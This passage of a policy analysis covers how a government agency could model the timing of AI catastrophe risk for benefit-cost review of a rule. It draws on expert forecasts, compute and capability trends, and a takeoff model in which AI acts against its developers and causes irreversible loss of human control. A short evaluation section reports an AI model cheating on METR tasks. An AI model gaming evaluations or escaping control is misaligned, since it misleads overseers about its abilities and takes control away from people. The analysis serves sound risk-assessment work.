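The experts' answers are closest to the first two rows, so the experts seem to expect most of the danger within about a decade of AGI. The match for 2030 is weak evidence, because it depends on how the analyst spreads arrivals before 2039, and the experts may have been thinking of AI that falls short of AGI. The 2050 figure is stronger evidence, because a permanently raised hazard produces less than a third of the experts' figure, and AI short of AGI would have to account for the rest.

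Models of AI progress support a fast transition in capability. In a reply to a reader, an author at the AI Futures Project reported that the modeled time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is one year under Kokotajlo's settings, and 1.75 years if one parameter changes. But the danger could last much longer than the transition, because the hazard stays high if superintelligent systems exist and nobody knows how to control them reliably, even after rapid capability gains end.

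### The time of perils

Philosophers have asked the same question about much longer periods. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", and the philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord argues that humanity gained the power to destroy itself before it had the wisdom not to, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He thinks risk that high cannot last, because either people will reduce it or a catastrophe will eventually happen.

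The arithmetic in the last step is correct. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 16%, so a long future requires the risk to fall. But that is not evidence that it will fall, or that it will do so by 2046.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, makes this objection in the 2023 article *High Risk, Low Reward*. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk r. The expected number of future centuries is then (1 − r) ÷ r, and removing all of this century's risk adds only one expected century, however large r is. Anyone who thinks reducing risk now has astronomical value must therefore believe the risk will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad is not convinced by the usual reasons for expecting such a drop. For example, settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid but much less from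 a hostile AI, which could follow them.

A more specific argument for a peak applies to AI. If the first very advanced systems are safe, they could help people find flaws in later ones, defend against attacks and enforce limits on dangerous development. If the first systems are unsafe, the catastrophe probably comes early. On this argument, little risk remains after a decade or two in either case. But one safe system does not stop a second company or government from building an unsafe one, and falling costs put the capability within reach of more people every year, so the hazard stays low only if someone keeps enforcing the limits.

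The hazard may also peak more than once. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has modelled other paths, including a series of dangerous periods separated by quieter ones. An analyst can account for this by applying the arrival formula to each milestone, with a separate G for each, and multiplying the survival probabilities if the risks are independent.

Thorstad attacks the claim that risk will be extremely low for thousands of years, which the astronomical argument requires. An agency needs a much weaker claim, because a rule analysis that ends in 2046 depends mainly on whether the hazard falls substantially within ten or twenty years of advanced AI's arrival. The time-of-perils debate leaves that open. I think some decline is more likely than none, because companies and governments would learn from early failures. Since that is a judgment about human behavior, the agency should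 also run the analysis with a permanently raised hazard.

### Mixing slow and rapid worlds

An agency that is unsure how fast AI will progress can pool scenarios the same way it pools forecasters' estimates, by taking an average of their survival probabilities weighted by each scenario's probability.

LEAP's window risks are 4.2% for the rapid scenario and 0.8% for the slow one. With a 25% weight on the rapid scenario, they average 1.7%, the same as the unconditional forecast.

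The 25% is an illustration, since LEAP's published scenario shares are predicted votes. As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, recommends, the survey should ask for the probability of each scenario directly. An analyst can also work backwards and find the weight that would make the two conditional forecasts average to the unconditional one:

| Date | Slow | Rapid | Unconditional | Implied weight on rapid |
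|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

The weights for 2030 and 2050 agree closely, which is some evidence that the experts were consistent. The higher weight for 2100 probably comes from leaving out the moderate-progress scenario. "Slow" and "rapid" describe progress only up to 2030, and a world with moderate progress by then could still reach AGI in the 2040s. A two-world mixture is therefore adequate for a window ending in 2046 but unreliable for the rest of the century.

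### Updating the curve each year

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about which of these worlds we are in, because survival is likely in both. Even twenty such years would lower the probability of the rapid world only from 25% to 24.4%. Evidence about AI progress is far more informative. If an observation is four times as likely in the rapid world as in the slow one, the odds of the rapid world rise from 1:3 to 4:3, which raises its probability from 25% to 57% and the risk for 2027 to 2046 from 1.7% to 2.8%.

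The AI Futures Project made an update of this kind in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. After evidence like this, a 75% weight on a world in which AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030 would be hard to defend.

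Most of the forecasters FutureSearch tracked moved their AGI dates later during 2025, but everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. An agency should expect its distribution of arrival dates to be out of date within months, so it should set the method in the proposed rule and rerun it with new forecasts before issuing the final rule.

The arrival model also changes as years pass without AGI. The analyst removes the arrival dates that have gone by and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, including the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100. With the LEAP dates, a danger period of ten years and a 12.9% chance of catastrophe after arrival, the risk at the end of 2036 would depend on what had happened by then:

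| Situation at the end of 2036, with no catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe, 2037–2056 |
|---|---|
| AGI has not arrived | 3.9% |
| AGI has just arrived | 12.9% |
| AGI arrived at the end of 2030 | 5.6% |
| AGI arrived at the end of 2026 | 0% |

Ten years without AGI would lower the risk by 2100 from 10% to 9.5%, because less of the century would be left. But the risk over the following twenty years would be higher than the 3.1% for 2027 to 2046, because the most likely arrival dates would be closer. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore not prove safety if AGI had not arrived during them.

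Years without a catastrophe after AGI arrives are better evidence, and the table understates their weight because it holds the 12.9% fixed. The risk falls in the third row only because six of the ten dangerous years have passed. The last row is zero because the model assumes that AGI raises the hazard for only ten years. If the increase were permanent, the hazard in 2037 would be as high as on the day AGI arrived.

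## Hazard that grows with compute and capability

An arrival model switches the hazard on at a single date. AI improves more gradually than that, and several groups measure the improvement. An analyst can use their measurements by making the hazard rate a function of a trend:

λ(t) = g(X(t))

X(t) is the measured quantity, such as the computing power used to train the largest models, and g converts it into a hazard rate. The cumulative hazard and the probability then follow as before. The method requires a forecast of X and a choice of g. There are good data on the recent path of X but none on g, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

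### Three measures of the same progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Fivefold annual growth is a doubling every 5.2 months.

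Developers also learn to get more from each operation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace still holds, "effective" compute, which combines growth in physical compute with these efficiency gains, grows about fourteenfold a year.

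Compute is an input to capability, so an analyst may prefer to measure what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

METR's time horizon measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then fit a curve that predicts an AI agent's success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is one half. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model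 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts the best models' time horizon at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

One recent year of progress can be measured as a fivefold increase in training compute, a tenfold increase in the time horizon, or a 14-point gain on an index. "Hazard proportional to capability" is undefined until the analyst picks one of these scales, and the choice can completely change the answer.

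### Gan's model of a takeoff

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out one such link in detail in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan follows a frontier lab month by month from the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone of fully automated software engineering, to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan calls this the takeoff period. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second.

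The lab's compute, K, doubles every six months. At full speed the lab spends half of it on capability research, 5% on safety research and the remaining 45% on serving customers. With x for the share that goes to capability research, capability grows at a rate of:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Gan sets ε at one half, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The function φ(F) measures how much AI models contribute to AI research, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff period. Compute grows eightfold in 18 months, which multiplies research speed by 2.8. Combined with the tenfold rise in φ(F), this makes research 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

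Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, at a rate of:

dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s)

Here s is the share of compute that goes to safety research, and y(s) equals 1 at the usual share of 5%. Gan measures S by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard. At the usual share, S grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. More compute helps only moderately, since S would grow 2.7 times as fast even if the lab put all its compute into safety research.

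The hazard rate combines all of this:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger per month of operating a model of capability F. The longer a deployed model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The second term contains the step hazard, k(F), the danger per unit of capability gained. This danger comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A lab that advances twice as fast incurs twice as much step hazard per month, but for half as many months. The distinction between state and step hazards goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Safety knowledge reduces both terms by the same proportion.

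Gan gives the full-speed path as a formula, from which these values follow:

| Months since the Automated Coder | Compute (start = 1) | Capability F | Hazard rate per month | Chance of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0047 | 0% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 4% |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 15% |
| 15 | 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 29% |
| 17 | 7.1 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 18 | 8.0 | 1 | 1.20 | 75% |

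The hazard rate rises about 250-fold in a year and a half, although compute rises only eightfold. If the rate stayed at its final value of 1.20 a month, the chance of catastrophe within one month would be about 70%. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes from the last three months.

### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% total in the last row is an input. It comes, along with the 18 months, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating frontier companies. The paper describes its authors as highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and gives the numbers "for the sake of example". In the same example, a government cap on each company's risk would lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan scaled the hazard to fit the 75% and chose the safety yield of 0.086 to fit the 40%.

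Most of the other inputs are Gan's assumptions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper with the same takeoff model, has a table that labels each number as a target, an assumption or a fitted value, and notes that they are not estimates of catastrophe risk. Two of the assumptions concentrate the hazard in the last three months. Gan places three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the upper half of the capability scale, and has progress accelerate so sharply that the lab crosses that half in three months. If capability rose steadily over the 18 months, the same three quarters would be spread over nine months.

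A longer takeoff changes this less than one might expect. In Gan's 36-month case, the path formula has the lab cross the upper half of the scale in about four months. But this result depends on the acceleration. Gan notes that published forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model have medians of 9 to 18 months for this stretch and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

The total can also be much lower. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats 75% as the upper end of a range and reports a 25% case. Gan also reruns the first paper's scenario at 25%, 10% and 5%, citing a 25% forecast of AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and the lower medians in surveys of AI researchers. Because the cumulative hazard scales down evenly, the hazard rates do too:

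| Total risk over the takeoff | Hazard rate per month at the start | Hazard rate per month at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0047 | 1.20 |
| 25% | 0.0010 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.0004 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

An agency that used this curve would have to supply a starting date. If the Automated Coder arrived at the start of 2029 and the total chance of catastrophe were 10%, the chance would be 1.2% in 2029 and 8.8% in the first half of 2030. Averaging over possible arrival dates would lower the peak in risk and spread it over more years.

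The agency would also have to check that Gan's catastrophe matches the event it is assessing. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, which need not kill a tenth of humanity and excludes deaths from deliberate misuse of AI. The main scenario also includes no hazard before or after the takeoff. In one of Gan's variants, a quarter of the cumulative hazard comes after the takeoff, and an agency whose window runs to 2046 would have to decide how many years that later hazard lasts.

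### Counting models

A much simpler approach multiplies the number of models by a risk for each:

hazard rate = covered models released per year × risk per model

This calculation has the same form as the NRC's for nuclear plants. An agency would probably have to estimate the number of covered models anyway, since the cost of complying with its rule depends on that number.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If each new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the 205 models added over those three years carry a combined risk of 0.2%. The risk is 0.05% in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, where investment stalls and about 50 models are added, and 0.45% in its aggressive scenario, where about 450 are added. This ninefold range comes entirely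 from the number of models and doesn't include uncertainty about the risk per model.

In the other forecast, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the number of covered models depends heavily on how a rule defines them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) finds that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows at an accelerating rate. If the threshold instead moves with the largest model, the count hardly changes. About 7 models a year are within half an order of magnitude of the largest (at least about a third of its compute), about 15 are within one order of magnitude, and 21 or 22 are within one and a half.

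If the risk per model is fixed, a moving threshold therefore reduces the exposure model to a constant hazard. To reach 10% by 2100, each model would need a risk of about 1 in 4,900 if the analyst counts 7 models a year, or about 1 in 10,500 if the analyst counts 15. The window risk is 2.8% in both cases.

A fixed threshold makes the hazard climb because more models cross it each year and each is assigned the same risk. That assumption is hard to justify. If compute grows fivefold a year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would use well under a thousandth of the compute of the largest run. Other companies would have had similar models for years, and defenders would have had that time to prepare, so the model would probably not pose the same risk as the first such model in 2025. An analyst could make the risk per model depend on capability, but the exposure model would then need the same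 unknown link between capability and risk as any other model.

Epoch AI's counts also include only publicly known models, so they would miss a company's most dangerous system if the company ran it internally and never announced it. They treat a base model and the versions that developers later build on it as one model. Counting releases captures only something like step hazard, not state hazard, which depends on how many copies people run, for how long, and with what access.

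### One total, several scales

Suppose the risk is 10% by 2100 and the hazard is proportional to training compute, which keeps growing fivefold a year. The year 2100 alone then accounts for 80% of the cumulative hazard through 2100, and 2099 and 2100 together account for 96%. The twenty-year window ending in 2046 accounts for (5^20 − 1) ÷ (5^74 − 1) of it, or about one part in 5^54 (a 38-digit number), so a rule that removed all of the risk in that window would have no measurable benefit.

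One reason to reject the extrapolation is that compute would have to grow by a factor of about 10^52 by 2100, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Growth must slow long before then, and two limits could start the slowdown. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which a longer run makes little economic sense. Epoch AI also notes that the top labs have expanded partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they hold most of that supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply does.

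In Epoch AI's median scenario for model counts, investment in the largest training run grows by only 20% a year after 2030. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at the current 49% a year, training compute would grow by about 79% a year. Even that rate is too fast to continue to 2100, because only about one part in 40 trillion of the hazard would then fall in the window. The curve therefore depends largely on when the growth stops.

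The table compares four measures under three assumptions about growth. Each entry is the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2046, with the total fixed at 10% by 2100:

| Hazard proportional to | Current growth until 2100 | Slower growth from 2031, none after 2040 | No growth after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | almost 0% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| METR time horizon | almost 0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
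| Logarithm of training compute | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Capability index | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Nothing (constant hazard) | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

In the middle column, compute grows by 79% a year from 2031 to 2040, and growth in the time horizon and the index slows in the same proportion as growth in the logarithm of compute. The logarithm and the index give the same answers because both rise linearly when compute grows exponentially.

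Both of those rows also need a starting level at which the hazard is zero. For the logarithm, the table uses a starting level of 10^26 FLOP, and uses 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest run at the start of 2027, ten times the estimate for xAI's Grok 4. For the index, the starting level is the score two years before the window opens. An analyst who used the logarithm of the raw number of operations, which is zero at a single operation, would get 1.8% in the first column instead of 0.9%, solely because of the different starting level.

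The last column shows that the choice of measure matters only while growth lasts. If progress stops after 2030, the hazard is flat for 70 of the 74 years, whichever measure the analyst uses. No entry can exceed 2.8%, because a hazard that never falls puts no more of a fixed total into the early years than a constant hazard does.

Much of this comes from scaling the hazard to a forecast for 2100. An analyst could instead scale the compute-based hazard to the LEAP experts' unconditional 0.3% by 2030. If compute grew fivefold a year, the chance of catastrophe would then pass 50% in the first half of 2034. The same experts gave 2% for 2050, so they clearly do not expect the hazard to grow that fast. Their implied annual hazard rises by only about 15% between the late 2020s and the following two decades, while compute at its current pace would grow more than 200-million-fold between the midpoints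 of those periods.

The experts may expect compute to level off, or they may think that danger depends only weakly on it. They may also expect protections to improve nearly as fast as capabilities, which S accounts for in Gan's formula. To hold a hazard steady against fivefold annual growth, S would have to rise by 1.61 a year. At Gan's fitted rate of 1.03 a year, the hazard would still grow by 78% a year. A trend-based curve that leaves out safety work therefore overstates how steeply the hazard rises, possibly by a lot.

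### How climate economists did it

Economists have long modelled environmental catastrophes whose probability depends on something people control. The closest precedent for AI is work on climate tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, where researchers also lacked a record of past events under comparable conditions.

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked experts how likely five tipping events were under different amounts of warming. They used the answers to derive conservative lower bounds on the chance of triggering at least one of the five: 16% for warming of 2 to 4°C above the 2000 level, and 56% for warming of more than 4°C. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points indicates the need for strict climate policy*, added a hazard that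 rises with temperature, calibrated to expert opinion, to a standard model of the climate and the economy. The possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax today by about 50% even under cautious assumptions, and by more than 200% for a fast and severe event.

Two invented warming paths illustrate the conversion. Probabilities of 16% and 56% correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.17 and 0.82. Suppose the first applies to a world that warms steadily by 3°C over a century, which adds up to 150 degree-years, and the second to one that warms steadily by 5°C, or 250 degree-years. The hazard per degree is then 0.12% a year on the cooler path and 0.33% a year on the hotter one. If the hazard were proportional to warming, these rates would match, so on these figures it must rise faster than that, which a single forecast could not have shown.

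Most AI surveys ask for the risk of catastrophe by a given date, which mixes a forecast of progress with a judgment about danger. A survey could instead measure state hazard by describing a level of capability and asking for the chance of catastrophe during one year in which the best AI stays at that level. A second question, about the risk of moving from one level to the next, would measure step hazard. The agency could then update the capability forecast every few months without asking anyone about danger again. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios are a step in this direction, but they stop at 2030.

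The precedent applies only partly to AI. Climate experts have an agreed temperature scale, and they can use physics and the geological record to learn something about what happens at each point on it. AI researchers have several scales, and they have no earlier period to study when such systems existed.

### Estimating a link without any catastrophes

The main objection to all of these curves is that nobody can estimate g from a record with no catastrophes. The existing record rules out only very high values. If about 30 models have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and none has caused a catastrophe, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the average risk per model is below 9.5%. The moving-threshold example requires a risk per model of 1 in 4,900. Ruling that out with the same confidence would take nearly 15,000 models without a catastrophe, or about 2,100 years at seven models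 a year.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence about the shape of the hazard curve. We would expect no catastrophe to date whether the hazard is constant or proportional to compute. The two assumptions imply different risks in future years, when a test would come too late to help. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that regulatory risk assessments must be forward-looking because a single failure is irreversible.

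Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes, so analysts could use them to estimate how steeply the hazard rises with capability. If serious but survivable incidents per million hours of use doubled with each tenfold rise in the time horizon, an analyst could apply that rate of increase to catastrophes and would need expert judgment only for the hazard's level. This assumes that catastrophes rise in the same proportion as lesser failures, which may be wrong, since the worst outcomes may need abilities that no current system has. The analyst would also need good data on use. Reported incidents can increase because more people run AI agents or because reporting improves, even if each hour of use is no more dangerous than before.

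Evaluations avoid some of these problems because testers can give successive models the same tasks. But their results depend heavily on scoring rules. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. A hazard rate proportional to the horizon would differ about 24-fold. The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

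Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the hazard is proportional to the horizon and scaled to a fixed total, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out, but an error in the growth rate compounds. For example, shortening a doubling time of 3.6 months by 10% makes the horizon nearly three times as long after four years.

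No capability test measures danger directly, since a model that can do harm may be well controlled. The AI Futures Project's proposal would produce something closer to a hazard rate. Third-party assessors with the same access as company employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a specified future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. After a few years, an agency could plot these figures against compute or an index and fit g to the points. It would be fitting g to judgments, with no catastrophes to check them against, but the assessors would at least have examined the particular systems they were judging.

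## How much the hazard curve changes estimated benefits

The example rule removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe over the twenty-year window. If the forecast probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 10% and the hazard is constant, the rule is worth $20.9 billion at a 3% discount rate. Other hazard curves that imply the same 10% probability by 2100 give values from about $1 billion to $61 billion for the same rule, harm and discount rate.

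### The benefit formula

In terms of the hazard rate, the value of a rule is:

present value = sum over t = 2027 to 2046 of D(t) × S(t) × λ(t) × s × L

D(t) is the discount factor and S(t) is the probability of survival to the start of the year. As before, s is the share of the risk removed and L is the harm. In 2036, under the constant hazard and a 3% discount rate, the discount factor is 0.744, the survival probability is 0.987 and the hazard rate is 0.142%. With s at one tenth and L at $10 trillion, their product is $1 trillion, so that year adds about $1.05 billion to the total.

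The calculations below use the exact chance of catastrophe in each year, S(t) × (1 − e^(−λ(t))), which is almost the same as S(t) × λ(t) at hazard rates this low.

The share s stays at one tenth in every year. A real rule might work better in some years than in others, but holding s fixed isolates the effect of the hazard curve. A fixed share also has some support from a model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a policy that moves computing power from an AI lab's customers to safety research during the takeoff period. The policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case. The probability falls by 32% in the first case and 44% in the second, but the cumulative hazard falls by about 48% in both.

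A cut in the hazard rate is worth slightly less than an equal cut in each year's probability, because a catastrophe averted in 2030 can still happen in 2040. For the curves in the next table, the difference is less than 4%.

### Four curves with the same total

All four curves below give a 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2100. The annual hazard is constant in the first, halves every ten years in the second, and doubles every ten years in the third. It might halve like this if the first advanced systems were the most dangerous and protections then improved steadily. The fourth curve uses the steps implied by the LEAP experts' rapid-progress forecasts, which happen to end at 10%.

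| Hazard curve | Hazard rate, start of 2027 | Hazard rate, end of 2046 | Chance by end of 2046 | Present value at 3% | Present value at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every ten years | 0.735% | 0.184% | 7.6% | $60.8 billion | $47.0 billion |
| LEAP rapid-progress steps | 0.251% | 0.206% | 4.2% | $31.7 billion | $23.0 billion |
| Constant | 0.142% | 0.142% | 2.8% | $20.9 billion | $14.9 billion |
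| Doubles every ten years | 0.004% | 0.017% | 0.19% | $1.3 billion | $0.85 billion |

The rule is worth 46 times as much under the halving curve as under the doubling curve at a 3% discount rate, and 55 times as much at 7%. Moving from 3% to 7% changes the constant-hazard result by a factor of only 1.4, and no row by more than about 1.5. Agencies have to show their results at both discount rates, but they face no comparable requirement to show a second hazard curve.

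Almost all of the difference comes from how much risk falls inside the window. Its timing within the window matters much less. At a 3% discount rate, each percentage point of risk in the window is worth $8.0 billion under the halving curve and $7.0 billion under the doubling curve. At 7%, the figures are $6.1 billion and $4.5 billion. An agency with limited time should therefore estimate the total risk by the end of 2046 before estimating how it is spread over the twenty years.

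A hazard that doubles every ten years grows about 7% a year, much more slowly than AI training compute. Even slower trends change the window risk substantially. It is 5.5% if the hazard halves every twenty years and 0.87% if the hazard doubles every twenty years.

An agency that has only a forecast for 2100 faces the full fifty-fold range, but forecasts for 2050 narrow it considerably. The halving curve implies an 8.2% chance of catastrophe by 2050, which is 82% of the century's total, and the doubling curve implies 0.27%, or less than 3% of the total. Every LEAP and 2022 tournament group fell between these extremes, with a median forecast for 2050 that was between 17% and 50% of its forecast for 2100. If the total is 10% and the hazard is constant up to 2050, the rule is worth $10.6 billion with a share of 17% and $31.2 billion with a share of 50%, at a 3% discount rate.

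That is still a threefold difference, twice as large as the effect of the discount rate. Individual forecasters probably differ by more, since the range covers only group medians. But asking one extra survey question reduces the uncertainty from fifty-fold to threefold.

### Whether the rule pays

Suppose the rule costs companies and the government $2 billion a year for all twenty years. This cost, like the $10 trillion harm, is an invented figure chosen for simplicity. Its present value is $29.8 billion at 3% and $21.2 billion at 7%.

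| Hazard curve | Net benefit at 3% | Net benefit at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every ten years | +$31.1 billion | +$25.8 billion |
| LEAP rapid-progress steps | +$2.0 billion | +$1.8 billion |
| Constant | −$8.8 billion | −$6.3 billion |
| Doubles every ten years | −$28.4 billion | −$20.3 billion |

The rule passes under two hazard curves and fails under the other two, at both the 3% and 7% discount rates. An agency could therefore get the answer it wanted by choosing the curve, while fully following the circular's instructions on discounting.

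Whether the rule passes a benefit-cost test depends on roughly how much of the 10% risk falls in the window. Each percentage point of risk in the window is worth about $7.5 billion at a 3% discount rate and a little over $5 billion at 7%, so about four of the ten points must fall before 2047 for the rule to pass. Reviewers who cannot agree on a hazard curve may still agree on whether that is likely.

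The curve matters less to whether the rule passes when the assumed harm is more realistic. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* values a life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and uses a US population of 330 million. At those values, the death of a tenth of Americans is a loss of $231 trillion, 23 times the example's $10 trillion, and every benefit in the earlier table rises by the same factor. The rule then passes easily under three of the curves. Under the doubling curve, the benefit is $30.2 billion at 3%, just above the cost, and $19.7 billion at 7%, just below it.

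The estimated benefits still differ about fifty-fold across hazard curves, but for a cheap rule against an enormous harm, even the lowest estimate can equal or exceed the cost. The choice of curve determines the outcome for expensive rules, for rules that remove only a small part of the risk, and for comparisons between a weak rule and a strict one. An agency also has to publish a benefit estimate, and it must explain a fifty-fold range even if every figure exceeds the cost.

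### How published analyses handled timing

Three published valuations of catastrophe prevention each depend on an assumption about when the catastrophe might occur. One varies the date of the catastrophe, but none varies the shape of the hazard curve.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of GDP a society should spend each year to lower the risk of extinction from AI. In the model, AI can cause extinction only at the end of a period of T years, with a 1% chance if nothing is spent. Spending can remove up to half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

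The baseline period is ten years. Jones also tries five and twenty:

| Years until the danger | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Total, in years of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.85 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.0 | 0.62% |

If the danger comes later, the society has more years to spend on reducing it, so it spends less each year but more in total, and ends up safer. But a later danger is less valuable to prevent, because people alive today will have fewer years of life left to lose when it comes, and Jones discounts the future at about 1% a year.

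In Jones's model, delaying the danger from five years to twenty changes the yearly figure by a factor of only 1.7. This doesn't show that timing hardly matters, because the period in the model always lasts until the danger arrives, so a delay can never move the risk outside the years that count. In an analysis that stops in 2046, a delay does move risk past the end date, which caused most of the fifty-fold difference.

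The low discount rate also lessens the effect. At 1%, a twenty-year delay reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe by only 18%, compared with 74% at 7%. Changing only the discount rate for the years before the danger to 7% in Jones's equation lowers optimal spending to 9.6% of GDP if the danger is ten years away and 3.0% if it is twenty.

The period the 1% covers matters even more. Jones describes it in one passage as a benchmark for the next two decades and in another as a risk over the next decade or so. These imply constant hazards of 0.05% and 0.10% a year. If the 1% instead covered the period to 2100, a constant hazard would put only 0.14% in the first ten years, and the best spending in the ten-year model would be zero. If the hazard halved every ten years, about 0.5% would fall in the first ten years, and Jones's result for that level of risk is spending of 8.3% of GDP a year.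 Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% probability would justify economically large action. The model supports this for a 1% risk in the next decade or two, but may not for a 1% risk by 2100.

Shulman and Thornley start from a forecast for a whole century, so they face the same conversion as an agency. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a 17% risk over a hundred years. They assume that the risk is the same in every decade, which gives a 1.85% risk for the next decade.

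They doubt this assumption themselves. In a footnote, they write that the critical period for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, and that much of the nuclear risk may depend on future technology. They also expect people to be better prepared in later decades, which at least partly offsets these points.

Their cost-benefit calculation instead uses an estimate of risk reduction that they defend directly. They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and judge that it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, preventing a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of the ways the world might turn out. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. To be conservative, they place all of the benefit at the end of the decade, which gives it a present value of $646 billion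 at a 7% discount rate.

Spreading the same reduction evenly over the ten years would raise the benefit to about $890 billion. Moving it later lowers the benefit. At a 7% discount rate, the measures' costs exceed their benefits if the averted catastrophes are more than 17 years away. At 3%, the limit is 39 years.

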